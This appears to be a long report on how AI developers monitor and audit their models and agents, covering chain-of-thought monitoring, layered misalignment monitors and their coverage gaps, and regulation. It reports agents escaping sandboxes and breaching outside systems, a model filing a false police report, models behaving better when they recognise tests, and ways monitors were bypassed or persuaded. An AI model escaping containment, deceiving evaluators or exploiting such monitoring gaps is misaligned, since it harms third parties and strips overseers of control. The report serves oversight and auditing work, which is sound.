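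An auditor can use the chain of thought as a source of hypotheses about why a model produced an output. If the bank's model writes that it refused the applicant because of her debts, the auditor can lower the debts in the file and run the model again several times. If it still refuses, the stated reason was at best incomplete. When a model writes down less of its reasoning, the auditor has fewer hypotheses to test. Readings taken between loops may eventually supply some hypotheses, but so far researchers have tested these readings only on small models.

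Auditors can't rule out a hidden behaviour in any of these models, and an innocent chain of thought is weaker evidence against one when the model can reason more without writing. Suppose a harmful plan would take a person about 20 minutes to think through. If the mathematics results apply to such plans, Sol would usually have to write some of it down, while Astra might not.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) considers what this means for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. If a safety case relies on reading the chain of thought, the developer has to keep the reasoning readable or train another model to translate it. The developer also has to show that the model can't cause a catastrophe through reasoning it never writes down.

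## Whether live monitoring works at the scale of deployment

Even when a model writes out its reasoning in full, somebody has to read it. OpenAI argued in *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) that a person can't realistically review 10,000 lines of complex code written by a better programmer. Companies therefore have other AI models do most of the reading. People see only the cases these monitors flag, and an alert helps only if somebody acts on it in time.

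### Blocking an action or reporting it afterwards

A blocking check runs before an action takes effect. When the bank's AI agent tries to pay out a loan, for example, software holds the payment until the check clears it. An asynchronous monitor reads the record afterwards, while the agent keeps working. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats the two separately, and counts classifiers, sandboxes and reviews of code changes as blocking measures. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) also distinguishes blocking safeguards from monitoring.

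A blocking check delays every action, including harmless ones, so it must be fast, and each false alarm interrupts someone's work. An asynchronous monitor can use a larger model and take several minutes, but the agent may do damage before it finishes. An agent that acts every five seconds takes 180 actions in 15 minutes, and a thousand such agents take 180,000. The delay hardly matters if the agent has only drafted a letter, but a bank can't easily recover a payment the agent has sent.

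Google's probes and Anthropic's newer real-time classifiers are fast checks for people misusing a model. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* points out that neither deals with a model that learns during training to evade the probes. To catch agents that misbehave on their own initiative, the large developers rely heavily on asynchronous monitoring.

OpenAI has another reason to monitor asynchronously during training. It has found that a model penalized for revealing misconduct in its reasoning may hide the misconduct and continue. According to the Indian business site NDTV Profit, the company therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor flags a training sample, and keeps the sample in training. This avoids teaching the model to hide misconduct, but the model also keeps any reward the misconduct earned.

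### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI described its four-layer internal system in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026). The early layers use little computing power, and the later ones use more on the cases that remain.

1. Probes scan the model's activations for worrying patterns. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible, even if they raise many false alarms.
2. A reviewing model reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate tests.
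3. An investigating agent reads the full history, reconstructs what happened and can run code in an isolated environment. Security investigators look for incidents that need a response, and alignment investigators look for behaviour worth studying.
4. For sensitive work, such as training runs and evaluations, a further automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs, other system records and past incidents. It then decides whether to alert a person.

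High-priority alerts usually reach OpenAI's staff within 15 minutes, and some critical ones pause the agent's work automatically.

The comparison with other records is valuable because the agent didn't write them. An agent can produce a misleading chain of thought, but it would have to break into another system to falsify a network log. That is harder but possible, since the agents in the Hugging Face attack also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

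OpenAI is still evaluating whether its probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. It therefore sends the reviewing model a random 5 per cent of the activity the probes don't flag, according to the technology site Diario TI (*OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face*, 2026). Training runs for the most advanced models and internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, go straight to the reviewing model.

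Even a good monitor can't catch problems in activity it doesn't review. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat an earlier version of the system, in use until 21 July. They found that the monitor ran only when an agent handed control back to the user, so an agent that kept working could postpone review indefinitely. The monitor also didn't cover the points at which an agent condenses a long session into a summary, so some Codex traffic may have gone unreviewed. Two settings controlled by the user's software switched off monitoring for new agents altogether.

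OpenAI says it has fixed most of these faults. For Codex and its most advanced training runs, it now runs the check after every turn and every summary, and plans to check at least every 30 minutes. METR found similar gaps at Anthropic in March. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that changing one setting at Anthropic made an agent's traffic much less likely to be monitored.

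These faults explain why *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that outside evaluators test a developer's claims about coverage and detection separately. A monitor could pass every detection test and still miss an agent that has found how to turn monitoring off.

### False alarms when misbehaviour is rare

OpenAI's post gives no detection rates, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose a company's agents carry out 1,000,000 tasks and misbehave seriously in 630 of them. Astra received serious flags at about that rate in OpenAI's simulated coding tasks (34 in 54,218), although a flag isn't proof of misbehaviour.

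A monitor with 95 per cent recall catches about 599 of the 630. If it also flags 1 per cent of the 999,370 harmless tasks, it raises 9,994 false alarms. Only 599 of its 10,593 flags are correct, a precision of about 6 per cent. If a person needs ten minutes to check a flag, checking them all takes about 1,770 hours, or nearly a year's work for one employee.

The company can add a second monitor that looks only at the flagged tasks. If it has 90 per cent recall, a 1 per cent false-positive rate, and errors independent of the first monitor's, it passes on about 539 real cases and 100 false ones, which a person can check in about 107 hours. Alternatively, the company can run both monitors on every task and investigate whatever either one flags.

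| Arrangement | Real cases caught | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 599 | 9,994 | 6% | 95% |
| Both monitors must flag | 539 | 100 | 84% | 86% |
| Either monitor may flag | 627 | 19,887 | 3% | 99.5% |

Requiring two flags makes the workload manageable, but the company misses 91 bad tasks instead of 31 or 32. A company could accept the extra misses for agents that sometimes exaggerate their test results, but hardly for agents that might break into another company's servers.

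OpenAI's own figures suggest how strongly a large developer has to filter sessions for human review. Accounts of a post it published in March 2026 describe an earlier monitor, built on GPT-5.4, that had reviewed tens of millions of agent sessions. It read the complete record of each session and rated its severity within 30 minutes of completion, according to AINews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks*. LLMBase's *OpenAI coding agents monitoring system tracks chain of thought for misalignment* reports that about 1,000 conversations received a moderate rating that called for human review, and none received the highest rating.

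That is at most one conversation in 10,000, while the first monitor in the example flags about one in 94. OpenAI's monitor may be far more precise, or OpenAI may have set the threshold so high that it misses more cases. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported through formal channels, but that check leaves out any cases employees didn't notice.

A correct flag may not mean that the agent is hostile. When Google DeepMind used a prototype to review about a million tasks by coding agents, most of the events it flagged came from misunderstandings or overeager agents. Somebody still has to look at these cases, because an agent can do damage by mistake, for example by deleting the wrong files.

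### Monitors that make the same mistakes

The second monitor in the example removes 99 per cent of the false alarms only because its errors are independent of the first monitor's. If it were a similar model that also flagged half of the harmless tasks the first monitor flagged, about 5,000 false alarms would remain, and precision would be only about 10 per cent.

Shared misses are harder to notice. Suppose both monitors accept a persuasive justification in 100 of the 630 bad tasks, and their recall on the other 530 is unchanged. Together they catch about 453 cases, so the true recall is 72 per cent. But precision falls only from 84 to 82 per cent, so the employees who check the flags would probably see nothing wrong.

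Some evidence suggests that monitors accept such justifications. METR used AI models similar to the ones under investigation to help analyse the Hugging Face attack, and the agents' reasoning often swayed those models. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called this analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. METR also examined an incident involving Anthropic's Mythos 5, in which a monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the actions when it could read the chain of thought and about 50 per cent when it couldn't.

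This is one incident, and Diario TI gives no false-positive rate for the monitor that couldn't read the reasoning. But it shows that more information can make a monitor worse. A developer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate if either run raises a flag, but this would produce more false alarms, as the table shows.

OpenAI's layers probably fail together less often than two copies of one model would, because the probes use activations and the last layer uses network logs. The reviewing model and the investigating agent seem more likely to miss the same problems, since both are language models reading the same agent's account of its actions. But the investigator has more to read and can test that account by running code.

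Using a weaker model as the monitor doesn't solve the problem. Anthropic's monitors are weaker than the models they watch, and METR found in March that very basic manipulation attempts fooled the monitors. At OpenAI, monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those built on two other versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, partly because OpenAI had tuned the instructions for Sol.

### The replay of the Hugging Face attack

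To test the expanded system, OpenAI ran it on the recorded behaviour of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped from their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI believes its staff would have had time to stop them.

The replay shows that the monitors recognise this attack, but it is a weak test because OpenAI expanded the system after the attack, knowing what had happened. A monitor that raised alarms constantly would also pass, so the result means little without a false-positive rate on ordinary traffic. According to Diario TI, no independent group has published a check of the replay.

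The recording also doesn't show how the agents would have acted if they had expected to be monitored. They might have written less or disguised their messages. When they were recorded in July, OpenAI wasn't running its misalignment monitors on the evaluations in which the attack began.

The greatest uncertainty is how the people who receive an alert will respond. According to OpenAI's technical report on the attack, staff had earlier warnings. On 27 June a security tool alerted them to an agent scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation whose agents were using a software store as a message board, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

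On 5 July, after the store had crashed, another alert led responders to evidence that someone had taken it over with administrator rights. The responders took the store offline, changed its settings and let the evaluations resume on 7 July. The agents found another way out within days. They breached Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity until 19 July.

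A misalignment alert with the agents' reasoning attached might well have alarmed the responders more than a network scan did. But the replay tests only the software, so it can't show this. To test the whole system, OpenAI could stage an attack without telling the responders and time how long they take to stop it.

A live case from September is better evidence, because the monitors faced a new escape and staff acted on the alert. During a training run, a model reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its most advanced models while it strengthened their containment. But this is a single success, and OpenAI's account wouldn't include an escape that every monitor missed.

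### Computing power, storage and staff time

Anthropic reported that its first real-time classifiers increased the compute needed to run its model by more than 20 per cent. Their successors, which use probes, add much less. Probes need almost no extra compute because they read activations the model has already computed. A reviewing model has to process the text again, which could mean hundreds of thousands of tokens for a long session.

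OpenAI's random sample also adds to the reviewing model's work. If the first monitor in the example were a set of probes, it would leave 989,407 tasks unflagged. A 5 per cent sample of these would give the reviewing model about 49,500 more tasks to read, almost five times the number flagged. The sample would include only one or two of the 31 or 32 bad tasks that the probes had missed.

Checking a smaller sample costs less but finds very little. For part of its internal traffic, Anthropic checks only a 0.2 per cent sample, so a single bad transcript there has a 1 in 500 chance of being read. The incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests were in this part of the traffic.

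Text takes little storage space. If each of the million tasks produces 50,000 tokens at about four bytes each, the text takes 200 gigabytes. The activations from just one layer of a model as wide as Gemma 4 26B-A4B would take about 280 terabytes, or 1,400 times as much. A company can easily store the text, but if it keeps only the text, it will have to run it through the model again to use a better probe developed later.

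Anthropic's experience shows why old text is worth keeping. In May 2025, a setting meant for internal use turned off both the blocking and the alert logs of its bioweapon classifiers on platforms where outside contractors rated its models' answers. The gap lasted 11 months and affected about 50,000 contractors, according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*. It covered 133 million exchanges, according to Constantin's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

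Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 reread all 133 million exchanges, and it flagged 1,197. Of these, 757 came from the company's own staff, 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards, and 62 came from neither. People read those 62 and a sample of 30 tests. They found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses, but none that were clearly malicious.

So a model and a few reviewers could recheck 11 months of traffic. The result depends on Sonnet 5's recall, though, since nobody read the exchanges it didn't flag. A company that kept its logs for six months, the minimum the AI Act sets for high-risk systems, could have rechecked only about half of the period.

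Staff time seems to be the tightest limit. OpenAI can't page staff around the clock for all its work because of false alarms. Only alerts from training its most advanced models can page someone at night. Other alerts go out during office hours, so one triggered at six on a Friday evening might wait 63 hours, until nine on Monday morning. The company has switched off alerts for internal Codex use.

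This matters for the replay because the attack came from evaluations, which seem to fall under the office-hours rule. According to OpenAI's timeline, an agent broke through the network controls late on a Thursday, and the breach of Hugging Face began on Saturday. Someone could have seen the alert on Friday. If the agents had started a day later, the 30 hours would have fallen within a weekend. For such cases, OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause an agent's work if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

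Human review at Anthropic can take much longer. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assesses the company's account of its safeguards. According to Diario TI's summary, it concludes that the risk is low mainly because the models' abilities are limited, not because of the safeguards, and that human review runs days behind. On 18 July one of Anthropic's models sent a false report to the police in Philadelphia, and the company discovered this on 28 September, 72 days later.

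### What a company can't measure in use

A company can measure its monitor's precision by having people check the flags. It can't measure recall this way because nobody knows how many bad tasks the monitor missed. This problem is called missing ground truth because there are no known right answers to compare the monitor's output with. AI 800-4, a March 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers this problem in monitoring deployed AI systems, along with measures of drift and definitions of an incident.

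Without ground truth, the usual way to test a monitor is to plant bad cases and count how many it catches. OpenAI does this with recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial transcripts. As with planted flaws, a good score may not carry over to real misbehaviour. Having people read a random sample of unflagged tasks avoids this weakness, but if 630 tasks in a million are bad, they would read about 1,600 for each bad one, and more if the monitor had already removed some of the bad ones.

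Drift is also harder to measure for language models than for credit scores, because the population stability index needs fixed categories and text has no natural ones. A company can track the topics of requests or how often agents use each tool, but it will miss any change that these categories don't capture.

If a new model receives fewer flags than its predecessor, as Astra did, it may be behaving better or just writing down less of its reasoning. The company can distinguish between these by running both models on the same planted cases and checking whether the monitor catches fewer from the new one.

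The number of incidents a company records depends on how it defines an incident. If an agent deletes a customer's files because it misread an instruction, one company might record an incident, while another might not because it counts only cases where an agent knowingly broke a rule. The attack on Hugging Face could count as one incident or as hundreds of unauthorised actions. Without a common definition, a regulator who collects these numbers can't tell whether a company with fewer incidents is safer or just counts differently.

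### What smaller deployers can do

A bank that rents a language model over the internet can log every input, output and tool call, and pay for a second model to review the logs. It can also set simple blocking rules, such as requiring a person's approval before an agent pays out more than 5,000 euros. It usually can't see the model's activations, so it has to rely on the provider for any probes.

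Some providers now pass alerts on to customers. OpenAI runs a version of its monitoring system when outside customers use tools with models that exceed its critical threshold for cybersecurity. The system can pause a conversation and automatically alert a business customer's security team, but it doesn't routinely refer cases to OpenAI's own reviewers, so the bank needs someone to receive the alerts. It covers only one of OpenAI's two main interfaces for developers, and it may have less context if OpenAI keeps no data under the bank's contract.

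With an open-weight model, the bank can build its own probes. *Rogue AI agents is surface level monitoring enough*, an essay on LessWrong, reports a probe on one such model, GPT-OSS 20B, that predicted with 90.3 per cent accuracy whether an agent's use of a tool was risky. Accuracy is misleading when bad cases are rare. In the example of the million tasks, a program that labelled every task harmless would be more than 99.9 per cent accurate but catch no bad cases. Before relying on such a probe, the bank would need to know its recall and false-positive rate on ordinary loan files.

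The bank does benefit from its small scale. Suppose its agent handles 2,000 loan files a month and misbehaves at the same rate as in the example, or once or twice a month. A monitor with a 1 per cent false-positive rate would raise about 20 false alarms a month, and one employee could check them all in an afternoon. The bank wouldn't need a second monitor to reduce the flags, so it could keep the first monitor's higher recall.

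But with only about 15 bad cases a year, the bank would learn very little about its monitor's recall from experience, so it would have to plant test cases or rely on the provider's tests. It can still do its own version of OpenAI's last layer by comparing what the agent says it did with the bank's payment records. If the agent reports that it refused an application but the ledger shows that the money went out, the bank can tell that something is wrong without seeing inside the model.

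## Who is in a position to monitor or audit

Where a model runs, as well as how it works, determines what anyone can check. A developer that offers a language model as an online service can scan every request to the service for signs of a cyberattack. If the developer also publishes the model's weights, a criminal can download the model and run it on his own computer, where the developer can't see his requests.

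### Five places to run a model

The table shows who can normally see each kind of evidence in five settings, though contracts differ.

| Setting | Inputs and outputs | Written reasoning | Activations | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Customer and developer | Developer; customers often get a summary | Developer | Developer |
| Cloud service under a no-retention contract | Customer; provider's software during the request | Provider's software during the request | Provider's software during the request | Developer, sometimes the cloud company |
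| Open-weight model on private machines | Operator | Operator | Operator | Anyone |
| Model on a phone | Owner; app maker if the app reports back | App maker's software; owner if the app shows it | Whoever controls the software | Anyone if open-weight, otherwise mainly the app maker |
| Model used only inside the laboratory | Laboratory's staff | Laboratory's staff | Laboratory's staff | Laboratory's staff |

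A model on a phone can work without an internet connection, so the owner may be the only person who knows that it ran. An app maker could build in a probe that sends an alert when the phone reconnects, but someone who installs an open-weight model can leave the probe out. Phones can hold only small models, which limits the harm for now, but *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that compression is moving abilities that once needed a data centre onto consumer hardware.

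A laboratory's own staff can see everything about a model that only they use. Outsiders may not know the model exists, and they can audit it only if the laboratory invites them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their full chains of thought. Each company also approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

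### Open weights before and after release

Before anyone uses an open-weight model, a bank, its regulator and a university can all examine the same model file. They can build probes, search for planted flaws and retrain the model to uncover hidden behavior. The regulator can also compare a checksum, a short code calculated from the file, to confirm that the bank has the version everyone examined. With a proprietary model, outsiders can run these checks only if the developer lets them.

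After release, the developer can't monitor the model, correct it or take it back. Users can also train it to stop refusing requests. Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling models in use and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial production. That finding holds only if the company running the model cooperates and its users aren't too skilled. None of the 20 was adequate against a state with advanced capabilities, and retraining the model removes any controls built into it. The ratings are largely one researcher's judgement. A second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five.

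Whoever runs an open-weight model can still monitor it live, as a bank can on its own servers. The difficulty is with operators who don't want monitoring. Ansari describes proposals for cloud companies to identify their customers and keep records, as banks do to prevent money laundering. These proposals would reach criminals who rent computing power, but not those who own their machines.

Inspection before release can't fully make up for this. Auditors can't yet rule out a hidden behaviour in a language model even when they have its weights, and they can't foresee what users will train it to do.

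### Keeping logs and protecting privacy

Many companies don't want an AI provider to keep their data. A hospital's requests may contain patient records, and a law firm's may contain a client's defence. Under a zero-data-retention contract, the provider deletes each request after answering it. The provider's software can still check the request while the model is running, but nobody can review it later.

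Suppose a thief steals a bank's password for a language model and spreads an attack over 40 requests in a week, each of which looks like ordinary debugging. A monitor that checks the requests one at a time may let them all through, while one with a week of logs might notice that the account had started probing other companies' servers. Logs also let a company correct its own mistakes. Anthropic needed its stored records to recheck 133 million exchanges that its bioweapon classifiers had missed.

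Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the data is stored in cloud infrastructure controlled by the customer. Anthropic worked on the system with more than 100 customers and planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention. Anthropic gives stolen passwords as one reason for needing to monitor traffic, and an honest customer would have good reason to keep the logs in such cases. The arrangement would presumably be less effective if the customer were the attacker.

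Encryption might let a provider check text that its staff can't read. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data, but it is still far too slow for everyday use with large language models. Confidential computing is more practical, and large cloud companies already sell it. The processor decrypts data only inside a protected area that the machine's operator can't read. A provider could run a probe there alongside the model and release only alerts. The processor can also sign a statement of which software it is running, so the customer can check that nobody has added a program that copies the text.

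However, a person usually has to read a conversation to check whether an alert is correct. When misbehaviour is rare, most alerts are false, so the provider must either read many innocent conversations or act on alerts it can't check. The provider also can't search deleted text for a kind of misuse that nobody had thought of at the time. And the protection depends on the hardware, where researchers have repeatedly found flaws. The threats Ansari lists include operators who subvert these signed statements or lie about which model they are running.

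A monitor can also run on the customer's own machines and send the provider only alerts or monthly totals. This keeps the text private and needs no new technology, so it would suit a bank that has to keep logs anyway. But the customer can switch the monitor off, or send some of its work to another copy of the model.

Ansari argues that checking every request affects users' privacy much more directly than checking a training run does, and that the legal rules for checking requests are less developed than the technology.

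### Why auditors want more than black-box access

An outside auditor of a proprietary model depends on what the developer provides. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that inputs and outputs alone aren't enough for a rigorous audit. With access to the model's internals, called white-box access, an auditor can use software to calculate which small changes to a prompt would make a forbidden answer more likely, instead of guessing. She can also retrain the model briefly to see whether a dangerous ability it seemed to lack comes back. The paper also recommends giving auditors the training data, code, documentation and results of the developer's own tests, because these suggest where to look for faults.

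*The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (Apollo Research, May 2026) adds a more recent reason, which is that models may behave better when they recognise a test. Researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 in an experiment. Its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent when they removed passages identifying the situation as a possible test, and fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent when they inserted such passages. An auditor with black-box access can't edit a model's reasoning, so she couldn't have run this experiment.

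Reading the chain of thought may not be enough either. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model wrote that it recognised a test in 0.8 per cent of cases, while tools that read its activations found signs that it recognised a test without writing so in 6.5 per cent. The tools can raise false alarms, so the real difference could be smaller.

Apollo therefore asks for outside evaluators to get the full chain of thought, activations, permission to retrain the model and versions with fewer safeguards. It also says that if a developer can suppress a model's awareness of being tested, outside evaluators should be able to do the same. More generally, it wants them to have access equivalent to that of the developer's own testers, unless the developer can show that outside evaluators don't need it. The EU's code of practice already says that adequate access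 for in-house evaluators includes, where appropriate, the chain of thought, activations and other internal data.

Apollo sells evaluations, so it would benefit from these rules, but the o3 experiment supports its position on test awareness. The case for access is weaker when auditors search for an unknown flaw. In the tests on models with planted flaws, the best additional tool was a black-box one, and skilled auditors with full access did worse than chance at finding models that hid their abilities. Equal access also has a weakness as a standard, because a developer that never studies its models' activations would not have to let outsiders study them.

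### What an auditor can conclude

An audit report should make clear how much the auditor had to take on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. Several of its authors work for organisations that do such audits.

| Level | What the auditor could conclude | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A particular system has the properties she tested, if the company's information is accurate | The best current practice |
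| AAL-2 | The company as a whole manages its risks as it claims, with less reliance on its own statements | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Similar conclusions about the whole company, with fewer assumptions and more confidence | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The company hasn't deceived her about anything that matters | Not yet feasible |

Suppose an auditor finds that a model resists requests for help with cyberattacks. At AAL-1, she can say that the version she received resisted her attempts to get such help, but not that customers get the same version or that the company isn't using a more dangerous one internally. At AAL-2, she would also look at internal use, security and how managers decide on releases, and would check more of the company's claims against records. Until AAL-4, she couldn't rule out that the company had prepared those records to mislead her.

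These levels measure confidence in what the company says about itself, but they don't remove the limits of the auditing tools. Even an auditor with complete access to an honest company can't rule out a backdoor in a language model if nobody has a method for doing so.

Brundage and colleagues also want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true, for example after a model update. They recommend full audits of slow-changing matters such as governance, extra reviews after releases and serious incidents, and automated checks in between.

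### How far the companies have kept their promises

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Both companies promised the evaluators access like an employee's. By late November, Anthropic had largely fulfilled its promise with one evaluator, while OpenAI had agreed to several narrower projects.

Anthropic first chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, for embedded evaluation. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that each company expected to invest at least 1 billion dollars in the field over five years, but most of the details were still open. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, and the two companies have run a joint business group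 since December 2025. In an open letter, evaluators say that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public without revealing the redacted material.

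METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. It would need the architecture to check whether a model complied with a limit on opaque depth, and customer data to examine how Anthropic's monitors perform on real conversations.

Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access. It sorts them into three tiers, and those in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier. The approval requirement falls short of Amodei's own standard, since he had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Anthropic says it keeps this right of approval over new evaluators while they learn how its models work.

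OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months. It will test four claims, including that training didn't encourage models to subvert their developers and that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within that run. The two haven't yet agreed on the scope of a further study of OpenAI's monitors.
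- Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire, an interpretability company, will study models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who collects these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the projects but says they provide nothing like employee-level access. None of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports a similar complaint from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale. No assessor can read the company's internal messages, and conversations with staff are mostly limited to people OpenAI has approved.

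Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week, but the logs don't show this and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits its conclusions. Assessors can also ask to speak to other employees. NPR quotes OpenAI's reply that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships.

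Some staff may hesitate to talk in any case. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, who led the 2025 paper on readable reasoning, believe the company dismissed them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC story.

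### Security and trade secrets

Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some would help attackers and some, such as information about training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Developers also worry that evaluators could carry secrets to a competitor. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report, says the measures under discussion included having company employees watch evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

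Leaks are a danger, especially leaks of the weights, because anyone who copied them could run the model without safeguards. But auditors rarely need their own copy of the weights. A developer can run the auditors' tools on its own servers and show them the results, and Apollo suggests isolated environments for the most sensitive tests. Even limited access reveals something about the model (the length of a list of activations shows how wide it is), so auditors would still have to sign confidentiality agreements. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share secrets on such terms with financial auditors, potential buyers and the specialists they hire to attack their systems.

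The proposed precautions also have drawbacks. An engineer is unlikely to describe a cover-up in front of a colleague from the legal department. Very few organisations can do this work, so barring them from serving two companies at once would leave some developers without an experienced evaluator.

Trade secrets are harder to deal with when they are also evidence of risk. How often a model reuses its layers could be valuable to a competitor, but it also affects how much of the model's reasoning people can read. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions, but readers can't judge whether OpenAI had a good reason for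 it.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much outside audits depend on the company's goodwill. METR and Redwood Research had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They needed six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They revised the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stand by their findings and say that, apart from the redactions, nothing important to their conclusions was removed. But they said that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced what they wrote and redacted.

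A court can compel a company to give access it hasn't agreed to. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If the case goes ahead, the state can ask a judge to order OpenAI to hand over internal messages that none of its four assessors may read.

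## What regulators could require of each kind of model now

Regulators can impose duties before better tools exist, but they need to know which duties they can enforce. Singer and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma in which rules written too early may lock in policies that don't work, while delay may leave people exposed to serious harm. Regulators can partly address this by sorting duties by how they would check them. Some duties concern facts that regulators can confirm from records or by repeating a test. Others concern test results, such as a monitor's recall, which are evidence, but only about cases like those in the test. Regulators can make a company publish these results without treating them as proof of safety. If they demand something that nobody can establish yet, the company can give them only assurances.

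### Duties for seven kinds of model

| Kind of model | What a regulator can require now | What she can require only as a disclosed test result | What nobody can verify yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular predictors | A record of each decision; error rates by group; changes that would have reversed a refusal; the formula, if the model is readable | How much accuracy a readable model would lose; how early drift checks catch a failing model | In opaque models, the true ranking of reasons and the absence of hidden triggers |
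| Standard transformer language models | Logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls; error rates on the tasks the provider names | Recall and false-positive rates of probes; auditors' success at finding planted flaws | The full reasons for an output; the absence of hidden behaviour |
| Reasoning models with readable reasoning | The same, plus stored reasoning and a monitor that reads it in risky uses | Monitorability compared with the previous model | Whether the text includes all the reasoning that mattered |
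| Models with recurrent depth or latent reasoning | Notice of the design before use; opaque serial depth; tighter limits on use | Monitorability at each loop setting; probe results between loops | What the model worked out without writing it down |
| Other architectures | Tests of outputs; a list of the tools that anyone has tested on this design; saved versions of models that keep learning | Results of probes and monitors on this design | Whether other results for transformers carry over; the absence of hidden behaviour |
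| Open-weight releases | Tests before release, including on copies retrained for harm; a checksum | How much retraining removes the safeguards | How people use the model afterwards |
| Agents with tools | Logs the agent can't edit; narrow permissions; a working shutdown; incident reports; a record of what the monitors cover | A monitor's recall on planted cases; response times in drills | Recall on real misbehaviour; the safety of every combination of agents |

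A product can fall under several rows, and a model can move between rows without a change of architecture. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. Their evidence comes from tests that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran before models were released. Regulators may therefore need to apply the stricter duties in the next row to the successor of a model whose reasoning is readable this year.

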